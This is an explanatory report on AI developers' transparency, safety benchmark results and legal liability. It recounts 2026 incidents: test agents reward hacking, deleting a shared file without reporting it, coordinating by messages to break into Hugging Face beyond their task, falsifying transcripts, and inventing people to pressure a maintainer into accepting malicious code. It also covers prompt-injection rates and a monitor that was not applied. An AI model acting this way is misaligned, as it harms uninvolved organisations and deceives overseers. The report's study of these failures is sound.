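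Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) includes more small companies. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models and asked each to report on itself. Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta and OpenAI did so, as did two much smaller firms, AI21 and Writer. The researchers collected the information themselves for Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI.

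IBM scored 95, while DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and the image company Midjourney 14 each. The average was 41, down 17 points from 2024, partly because the researchers had made several indicators stricter. Among the six companies that have appeared in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI led in 2023 but are now fifth and sixth, while AI21 is first and Anthropic second. Anthropic disclosed a good deal even though it declined to fill in the form.

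The researchers found that companies selling mainly to other businesses disclosed far more, especially about what goes into making a model. A business that is responsible for a model's mistakes has reason to ask how the developer made it, so demanding customers may increase transparency more than public attention does. Outsiders need disclosure to check whether a company took precautions, though disclosure is not itself a precaution.

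Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer either group's request, and they have the four lowest scores on the AI Safety Index. Careless companies may ignore surveys, or ignoring a survey may lower a company's score. Z.ai answered and scored only 0.01 higher than Alibaba, so answering probably does not raise a score much by itself.

### How the models behave

Tests of the models themselves do not depend on what a company publishes. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker includes a test of reward hacking, where an AI agent finds a shortcut that satisfies the check on its work without doing the job properly. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report this.

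*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent cheated.

| Model (maker) | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
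| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The error ranges are wide enough that the order of the models near the top is uncertain. The true rate for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. But Google's rates of 8.0% and 62.8% are much too far apart for sampling error to explain, so a single grade for a company would hide large differences between its models. Anthropic's rate also fell from 14.1% to 4.1% between two versions of the same model, so a developer's results may depend heavily on how recently it worked on the problem.

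Models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot all cheated in more than 10% of runs, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. These models did worse than the newest ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, but the two worst results came from frontier labs.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built a separate test called CheatBench. Its figures are higher, with 78% for Grok, 75% each for Gemini and DeepSeek, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. The two tests use different tasks, so their percentages cannot be compared directly, but both rank Grok among the worst and Anthropic's model among the best.

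Even models from the most closely watched developers cheat on tests. Britain's AISI counted an action as cheating if it broke a test's rules or went beyond the permitted targets. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 11.4–14.1% for three OpenAI models and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, over 475 runs each. The true rates could be higher, because AISI used a second AI model to search the records and it may have missed some cases. AISI concluded that the details of a model's training, and not just its ability, substantially affect how much it cheats, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. If that is right, developers can reduce cheating, and a high rate is partly a sign of neglect.

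Some of the rankings reverse in tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page, so that the agent will follow them. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that Gray Swan's attacks succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7% and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3%. Lack of money is unlikely to explain Nvidia's result. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers, which gives it a reason to keep them happy. It also develops benchmarks with Nvidia, but the poor result for Nvidia's model is some evidence that this did not soften the scores.

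### Moonshot's filtered training data

Moonshot, a follower that the AI Safety Index leaves out, removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro as a precaution. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have had.

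Filtering suits an open-weight model because users can train away a refusal more easily than they can restore missing knowledge. But the effect was small, and the released model still did more than twice as well on the test as its predecessor. Prompt injection also often succeeded against the same model, which shows that care in one area does not guarantee care in another.

### Why some developers get low marks

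A small company has fewer people to run tests and write policies, which may explain part of Mistral's and DeepSeek's results. Lack of staff is a poor excuse for xAI, where the panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, or for Alibaba. A start-up can also write a basic framework, as Magic did. Controlled trials of whether a model helps people do harm cost much more, and reviewers found that none of the nine companies had run one on the model under review.

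Outside pressure has mixed results. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the winter and summer editions of the Index. xAI, which had an order from the FTC and a testing agreement with the US government, fell from fourth to seventh. Mistral came last although it is based in the European Union, which has the broadest AI safety law. But the European Commission could not enforce that law's duties for general-purpose models until August 2026, two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence, so the next edition will be a fairer test of the law's effect.

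National rules probably explain part of the Chinese companies' low marks. Chinese law requires developers to register their algorithms, pass security assessments before launch and label AI-generated content, with fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. Because the state sets these requirements, companies have less reason to publish promises of their own. The institute gave its seven reviewers a summary of the Chinese system, and one of them, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing. But no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses the severe risks of frontier models. Complying fully with Chinese law would therefore leave most of the gap in risk assessment, where all three Chinese companies got an F.

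Chinese developers may also publish less in English, so graders miss some of what they do. Their grades for current harms partly fit this explanation. That category uses benchmark scores, which do not depend on the language of a company's policies, and Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C- in it, though DeepSeek got a D-. Language cannot explain the failing grades of xAI, which is American, or most of Mistral's.

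Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports Mistral's objection that the Index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers decide how to adapt a model and can add the safety controls they need. The objection is partly fair, because the Index gives credit for filters and monitoring that only the host of a model can provide. But Mistral also did badly on the safety benchmarks, and two other developers of open-weight models, Z.ai and Alibaba, did much better. In the Stanford study, the five open-weight developers outscored the eight closed ones on average.

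Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Such a panel may grade every company harshly, which would make the ranking more reliable than the grades themselves. The reviewers' views probably affect the existential safety grades most. Averaging the grades for the other five domains gives the same ranking, except that Alibaba and Z.ai, which were nearly tied, swap places.

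### Promises that depend on rivals

The same reviewers found that the leading developers had weakened their precautions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each promised to pause if a model approached a danger threshold, regardless of what competitors did, and each had loosened or dropped that promise. All four were among the eight companies that METR said in December 2025 had set conditions for stopping development.

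Anthropic replaced its promise with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without similar protections. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The companies can reply that a lab that stops alone only gives the lead to a less careful one. If they act on that reasoning, a trailing developer without safeguards can also cause the labs that governments watch most closely to lower their standards.

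The frameworks have other weaknesses. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and reviewers could not tell who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without senior management's agreement. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it said the testing finished only after the model had been broadly used inside the company.

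## Who is harmed when a developer's safeguards fail?

The best-documented safety failures of 2026 happened while companies were testing models. Testers switched off safeguards, gave the models hacking tasks, and relied on isolation to keep them away from real targets. In several cases the isolation failed or testers had left the models connected to the internet, and the models attacked organisations that had not agreed to take part.

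### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a website where developers publish open-weight models and datasets. In September 2026 it had 18 million individual users and 200,000 business clients, according to Fortune (2026), and Nvidia had agreed to buy it for $13 billion. It is successful but small compared with OpenAI, whose yearly revenue was about three times that price.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must attack software to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the tasks, so some were probably impossible. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, most of which were supposed to have no contact with the internet or one another. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release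 did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use in a protected form, played a smaller part.

The table follows OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and shows who knew what at each stage.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | During training, agents pass messages to one another and reach the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI |
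| 27 June | A security tool flags suspicious activity by agents in a hacking test | OpenAI's on-call staff, who let the test continue |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over one of its internal services, repairs it and restarts the tests | OpenAI's security team, whose leaders do not realise how much the agents are communicating |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which stops the intrusion but cannot identify the attacker |
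| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes an account of the attack | The public |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as one of its customers, to check whether OpenAI's own data is safe | Nobody has yet connected the attack with OpenAI |
| 19–20 July | An alert about other agent activity leads OpenAI to evidence that its models were involved | OpenAI, which tells Hugging Face on 20 July |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its first statement | The public |

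The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with discovering the activity, which the team did six days after the attack had ended and three days after Hugging Face had made it public. OpenAI later added that the agents had used accounts belonging to four people or organisations on four other online services, and said it would notify the owners of those services directly.

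OpenAI had a system that scans models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI later calculated that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may misbehave, work in its offices for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity began with agents that were stuck on impossible tasks.

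The investigators also corrected OpenAI's July statement that its models were after the test's answers. They found that agents had worked out the answers within hours. In their written reasoning, the agents wrongly assumed that the automatic grader would reject an answer obtained by cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. In August, OpenAI largely agreed with this account and added that the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

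Some agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task but carried on. Others refused to take part. A developer therefore can't rely on a model's good behaviour in some runs for containment, because when thousands of copies run at once, a minority can do the damage.

The investigation was only partly independent. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though the investigators state that the report discloses any removal important to their conclusions. They used AI agents, which they call often unreliable, for much of the reading, and agents in the incident had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. They also admit that some of their editorial decisions took into account the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting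 outsiders in. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's own response, so OpenAI remains the main source for what its staff knew and when.

### What the breach cost each side

Hugging Face closed the weakness, revoked the stolen credentials and began replacing many others as a precaution, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It hired outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to the police before anyone knew who was behind it. It also advised its users to replace their own access credentials, which gave a very large number of people a little work. Staff could not always tell malicious code from the harmless test code the agents had left, and when in doubt they rebuilt the machine. They rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which draws on the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident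 Initial Post-Mortem* (2026). The only customer data affected was five benchmark datasets, according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*.

Other developers' safeguards also hindered Hugging Face's investigation. It first asked leading commercial models to analyse the attack logs, but their filters could not distinguish a victim from an attacker and blocked the requests. It instead ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers and used it to reconstruct about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to its later account, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has an interest in telling this story, but it added that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. OpenAI has since given it access through a programme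 for approved defenders.

Most of the published cost figures concern OpenAI. It used 3 million hours of chip time on the investigation, which *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) values at $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could have done that work in a few hours, and the company may have moved the chips from other research. Delay and tighter controls probably hurt OpenAI more than the chip use did. The company paused part of its training for two weeks and expects its new safeguards to add about 20% to the compute needed for some kinds of training, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI told reporters that these safeguards were not a direct reaction to the breach alone.

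OpenAI accepted that the incident "should never have occurred" and that some of the early signs should have prompted a faster response. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also asked for the full records of what the agents did and $100 million worth of compute for building defences. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to this by late July, according to Ticong's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M*. The sum is less than a day of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026. Delangue does not intend to sue, according to TechSpot. Apart from technical help, OpenAI's only known costs were for its own repairs and protection.

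### When the tester is the source

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI made the models and ran the test. Other incidents that summer came from organisations testing someone else's model.

In late July, Britain's AISI ran a simulated hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and had the developers' permission to switch off their filters. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

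AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. Before publishing its account on 4 August, AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project, and they worked together to remove what the agent had left and warn the users it had contacted. AISI found no resulting harm, but concedes that in several cases the outcome depended on someone being alert.

The tester and the model's maker both contributed to this. AISI granted the internet access, did not monitor the runs live and, in some of them, gave instructions that made the challenge look impossible. But Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. It misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%), while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (3%), which suggests that how Anthropic trained the model also mattered. Some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left online, so the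 runs were not independent and the comparison is weaker than it looks.

Irregular, a private firm that tests models for several frontier labs, caused the other main group of incidents by mistake. It typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests. For one scenario, its engineers made up a company name that turned out to match a real website, and they left the test connected to the internet. In a small number of runs, models attacked the real site instead of the simulated one, according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*. The site lacked common protections, so most frontier models could break into it, and Irregular argues that the episode reveals little about any particular model. That is fair to the developers, but it also means the tests hit an organisation poorly placed to defend itself.

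After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents of its own across six of them, the earliest from April (Willison, 2026). It began the review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests that day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organisations, except one that it could not reach. By then, an organisation whose systems a model had entered in April had gone about three months without hearing about it from Anthropic.

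Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had also attacked another company because of Irregular's error. The model altered that company's systems, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Two days after the disclosure, Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with questions about Meta's safeguards and containment. It is reasonable to question Meta, which hired Irregular and agreed to test with weaker protections. But Irregular set up the test environment, and the safety laws described earlier put duties on developers, not on the firms that test for them.

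The problem did not end that summer. In October 2026, agents run by another testing outfit, Trajectory Labs, probed the website of Epoch AI.

### Maintainers and everyone who has to patch

The person who stopped AISI's worst incident was reviewing code for an open-source project. Many maintainers of such projects are volunteers, though large companies build products on their work. An agent can quickly send a maintainer proposals and messages under several names, while a person needs time to check each one. A less careful or more tired reviewer might have accepted the code and passed it on to the project's users.

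Flaws that AI discovers also create work for people who had no part in the test. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown weaknesses in a program that OpenAI used internally, made by the software company JFrog. OpenAI reported the weaknesses and helped JFrog check the fixes, but everyone else who runs the program still has to install them. Deliberate searches for flaws create work too. Someone had to fix the flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found in Firefox, and the test of GLM-5.3 showed that attackers can exploit a flaw before users receive a fix.

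Patching in a hurry can also cause harm. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press linked these events to AI only indirectly, through organisations' rush to patch flaws that AI had found. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such patching. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage. The evidence that AI-driven patching caused harm that week is therefore limited to one agency. Smaller organisations without security staff still face the same choice between installing a fix quickly, which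 risks an outage, and waiting, which risks an attack.

### What the record hides

Nearly all of these incidents involve famous developers. That may be because their models are the most capable, or because they are the ones who look for and report failures.

Searching logs for accidents is expensive. OpenAI's staff used AI to scan more than 7 billion log entries, at an estimated cost of $4–15 million, which would have been between 4% and 15% of Z.ai's revenue for 2025. A start-up that keeps few logs could have a similar accident and find nothing to disclose. The affected organisation might not find out either, since few organisations have security teams as capable as Hugging Face's.

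Even a company with the money to monitor its models may not disclose what it finds. Google learned in July that its models had entered the systems of three real companies, but did not make this public until the Wall Street Journal asked in September (Willison, 2026). Google's explanation was that the models had done no harm and had stopped as soon as they recognised that the company was real. By that standard, a developer would disclose an intrusion only if it judged the intrusion harmful.

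Incident databases inherit these gaps. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers AI incidents largely from news coverage and summarises them with AI. Its entries on Irregular's faulty test are a good example of the difficulty:

- *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) has the date 1 September, a month after Anthropic's disclosure.
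- *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) mentions changes to the other company's systems.
- *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) appears to describe the same event, but reports no damage.

So one contractor's mistake became at least three entries, all with a large developer in the title and none with Irregular. Counting entries by company would make Meta look worse than it was and leave out the small firm that set up the test.

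Incident counts cannot establish whether large or small developers do more harm. If both groups failed equally often, but a database recorded eight in ten failures at large firms and only one in ten at small firms, it would show eight times as many incidents at large firms.

Small developers may actually have fewer accidents of this kind because they run fewer tests. Intrusions occurred in six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a firm that ran 1,000 similar tests would have about a 4% chance of at least one intrusion. The rate comes from a few badly configured tests, so another firm's could be much higher or lower.

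Harms at smaller companies are easier to see when the victims know whom to blame, as the parents who sued Character Technologies did, but the victim of a break-in often doesn't know who is responsible. Hugging Face could not tell at first whether its attacker was using a commercial model or an open-weight one, and it found out because OpenAI searched its own logs. If the attacking agents had been running on a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, its developer would have had no logs to search, and the source of the attack would probably have remained unknown.

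## Who pays for the harm?

To get compensation, a victim needs legal grounds for a claim and a defendant with enough money to pay it. Hugging Face had at least an arguable claim against a wealthy defendant after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, though it has no plans to sue. Someone harmed by a small developer may find it harder to get compensation, because the developer could lose in court and still be unable to pay.

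### How responsibility divides along the chain

Victims usually claim negligence, which means proving that the defendant took less care than a reasonable company would have and that this caused the damage. Any company in the chain can be negligent. A model maker might skip a test, a downstream developer might remove a filter, and a deployer might rely on a chatbot that gives wrong answers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because the chatbot on its website had misdescribed its refund rules. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

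Negligence is harder to prove when an AI agent does something nobody asked for. The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, who points out that OpenAI would have been liable if one of its employees had broken into Hugging Face. Employers are liable for wrongs their staff commit at work, but no such rule exists for AI agents, so the victim has to show that the company itself was careless. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington thinks OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent in its defence. Companies sued over later incidents could not use that defence, because they should have foreseen them.

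Under a California law in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.

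Under product liability, the victim has to prove that a defect in the product caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. This is a form of strict liability, which means liability without fault. Some proposals would also drop the need for a defect. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, compares this to the rule in many places that a tiger's owner is responsible for anyone it hurts, whatever precautions the owner took. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, would put advanced AI in the legal category that American courts use for activities such as blasting, arguing that some of its risk to digital infrastructure will remain whatever developers do. Kahn warns that strict liability might not work and could discourage open-source development.

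Contracts then shift the cost from one company to another. Standard terms for AI services usually cap what the supplier owes at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. A software firm that paid $120,000 for access to a model and lost $5 million because the model failed could recover at most $120,000. A large customer may be able to negotiate a higher cap, but a small one normally has to accept the standard terms, and so bears most of the risk of a model it did not train and cannot inspect. Deployers also use contracts to shift losses. For example, JPMorgan leaves losses caused by its AI agent with the customer, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). But a contract binds only those who agree to it, so a stranger injured by the product can still sue the model maker.

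### Garcia v. Character Technologies

One American case tested how far responsibility extends when a small company builds on a large one's technology. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on Character Technologies' app, and she argued that the app's design was dangerous to children. In May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all her claims go forward (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, 2025). The court had not yet heard evidence and was required to assume that her allegations were true.

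The companies argued that the app was a service rather than a product, and that the US Constitution protected the chatbot's words as speech. The court was not prepared to call the words speech at that stage. It accepted that the app was a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not for complaints about the ideas the characters expressed. This gives developers a reason to examine their design choices, though a chatbot's design and words are difficult to separate.

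The claims against Google matter more for the supply chain. The start-up's founders had built chatbot technology at Google and left in 2021 after the company declined to release it. Garcia alleged that Google contributed AI technology to the app, as well as the chips and cloud services it needed to exist. The court held that this could make Google liable as the maker of a component. Merely showing that the start-up used technology similar to what Google had made public would not have been enough.

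The court also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly helped the start-up distribute a defective product. Google's employees had studied the dangers of its chatbots, and Google had allegedly tailored its cloud services to the start-up's needs. A cloud company that sells the same service to everyone would have a much better defence. Google replied that it was entirely separate from Character.AI and "did not create, design, or manage" any part of the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

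In August 2024, Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a licence to its model, and Google rehired the founders. Garcia alleged that the deal left behind "a shell of a company". If she was right, Google was the defendant best able to pay.

The case ended without a verdict. In January 2026 Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the suit but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on terms that the court documents did not disclose, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit alleging chatbot pushed teen* (2026). Other courts can adopt the Florida court's reasoning but do not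 have to.

In October 2026 Kahn reported that Character.ai had filed for bankruptcy. The settlement terms are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the money was to come from Google. Anyone who brings a new claim against the start-up will have to seek payment alongside its other creditors.

### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, settles one of the questions in the Garcia case under European law. It defines software as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud, and treats an AI developer as a manufacturer. The directive covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under a 1985 directive, so both sets of rules will apply for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product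 Liability Directive* (2026). An existing chatbot could still come under the new rules, because a substantial modification, even one delivered as a software update, makes it a new product.

Claimants still have to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works.

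Several companies can owe the same damages. If a defective component makes a product defective, the injured person can claim the full sum from the maker of the product or the maker of the component. In a hypothetical case, an app company with €500 million in assets uses a voice model from a start-up with €2 million, and a court awards an injured user €5 million. The user can collect the full amount from the app company, which can then try to recover the start-up's share. If that share is €4 million, the app company will get at most €2 million, and the start-up will be bankrupt.

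The directive lets the app company give up this right of recourse in advance, by contract, if the supplier is a small software firm. The EU defines a small firm as one with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million, counting linked companies. The waiver makes selling to a large company safer for a start-up, and it gives the large company more reason to check the software itself. It does not protect the start-up if the user sues it directly. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that the German and Slovak draft laws leave this rule out, and that the German government considers it unnecessary because existing contract law already allows such waivers.

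Open-source developers have a wider exemption, because the directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product that it sells, the company is liable for defects in the software, not the original developer. Courts will have to decide whether the exemption covers open-weight models, because most are not fully open source and many developers publish weights to attract paying customers. A company that substantially modifies someone else's product and puts it on the market is treated as its manufacturer, but can escape liability by proving that the defect lay in a part it did not change. That will be hard to prove after fine-tuning, which can alter a model's behaviour well beyond the task it was tuned for.

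The directive's largest gap is in the kinds of harm it covers. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. The directive excludes property used only for work, any data used for work, purely financial losses, and privacy violations by themselves. A family in Garcia's position could therefore claim under the directive, but Hugging Face could not, and neither could a bank customer whose AI agent made a bad payment.

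Most governments are also keeping a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. AI developers are likely to use it often, because they regularly find unexpected abilities in their models. However, the directive's preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

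Each member state must write the directive into its own law. By August 2026 only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had done so, according to Freeman and colleagues. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Private parties normally cannot sue each other under a directive until national law implements it, so victims in countries that are late may have to wait. Britain is considering similar rules, but its Law Commission will not report until late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

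### Attempts to widen or narrow liability

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law for negligence claims. It would have let courts presume that a company's fault had caused the harm, unless the company disproved it, and order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). It formally withdrew the proposal that October. Italy has since adopted its own presumption, and a victim there can also claim directly from the company's liability insurer, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*.

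The incidents of summer 2026 reopened the debate over AI liability. In October, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law, and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants it to cover testing and development, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). That would fill a gap, since a model under test is not yet on the market. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But fines under safety laws go to governments rather than to victims, so the AI Act cannot replace liability rules.

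Some American proposals would expand developers' liability, and others would limit it. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products under federal law and stop developers from using contracts to escape liability. SB 3444, a bill that OpenAI supported and the Illinois legislature considered in 2026, would shield the developer of a frontier model from liability for the largest harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, if the developer had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A careless developer could therefore be liable for a small accident but not for a disaster. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a framework that would make companies liable if their models can carry out cyberattacks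 on their own, according to Stanciuc.

Several cases against OpenAI over its agents are under way, but none is a claim for damages by a company the agents attacked, so Hugging Face may receive nothing even if they succeed. A Californian nonprofit sued under a state unfair competition law, and Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures approved by an outside group, according to The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?*

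### The judgment-proof problem

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) why liability does too little to make a company careful when the company cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. Its owners can lose no more than the company has, so they ignore any harm above that amount.

Suppose a precaution costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%. On average it prevents $10 million of harm (1% of $1 billion), so it is worth buying. A firm with $10 billion in assets would have to pay for the whole accident, so it takes the precaution to save $10 million in expected damages. A firm with $50 million can lose only $50 million, so the precaution saves it just 1% of that, or $0.5 million. It does better by keeping the $2 million and running the higher risk.

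That calculation assumes strict liability. Under negligence, a firm that takes the precaution owes nothing if the accident happens anyway, provided the court agrees it was careful enough. The precaution therefore removes the whole 2% chance of paying, which gives the firm more reason to take it than under strict liability.

| Firm's assets | Saving under strict liability | Takes the precaution? | Saving under negligence | Takes the precaution? |
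|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $0.5 million | No | $1 million | No |
| $150 million | $1.5 million | No | $3 million | Yes |
| $10 billion | $10 million | Yes | $20 million | Yes |

The firm needs assets of more than $200 million to take the precaution under strict liability, but only $100 million under negligence. A negligence rule therefore makes more small firms careful, but it leaves victims uncompensated when a careful firm has an accident.

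Small firms also have too strong an incentive to start risky projects. Without the precaution, the average harm is $20 million, but the firm with $50 million expects to pay only $1 million, so it would go ahead with a project that earned it $3 million.

Large companies have the same problem when the harm is big enough. If an accident would cost $10 trillion, a precaution that cuts its chance from 2% to 1% prevents $100 billion of harm on average. The firm with $10 billion saves only $100 million, so it would reject the precaution if it cost $200 million. No company could pay for a pandemic or a long failure of a national power grid, so the largest developers are better defendants than small ones for ordinary accidents but not for the worst ones.

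### The Clearview settlement

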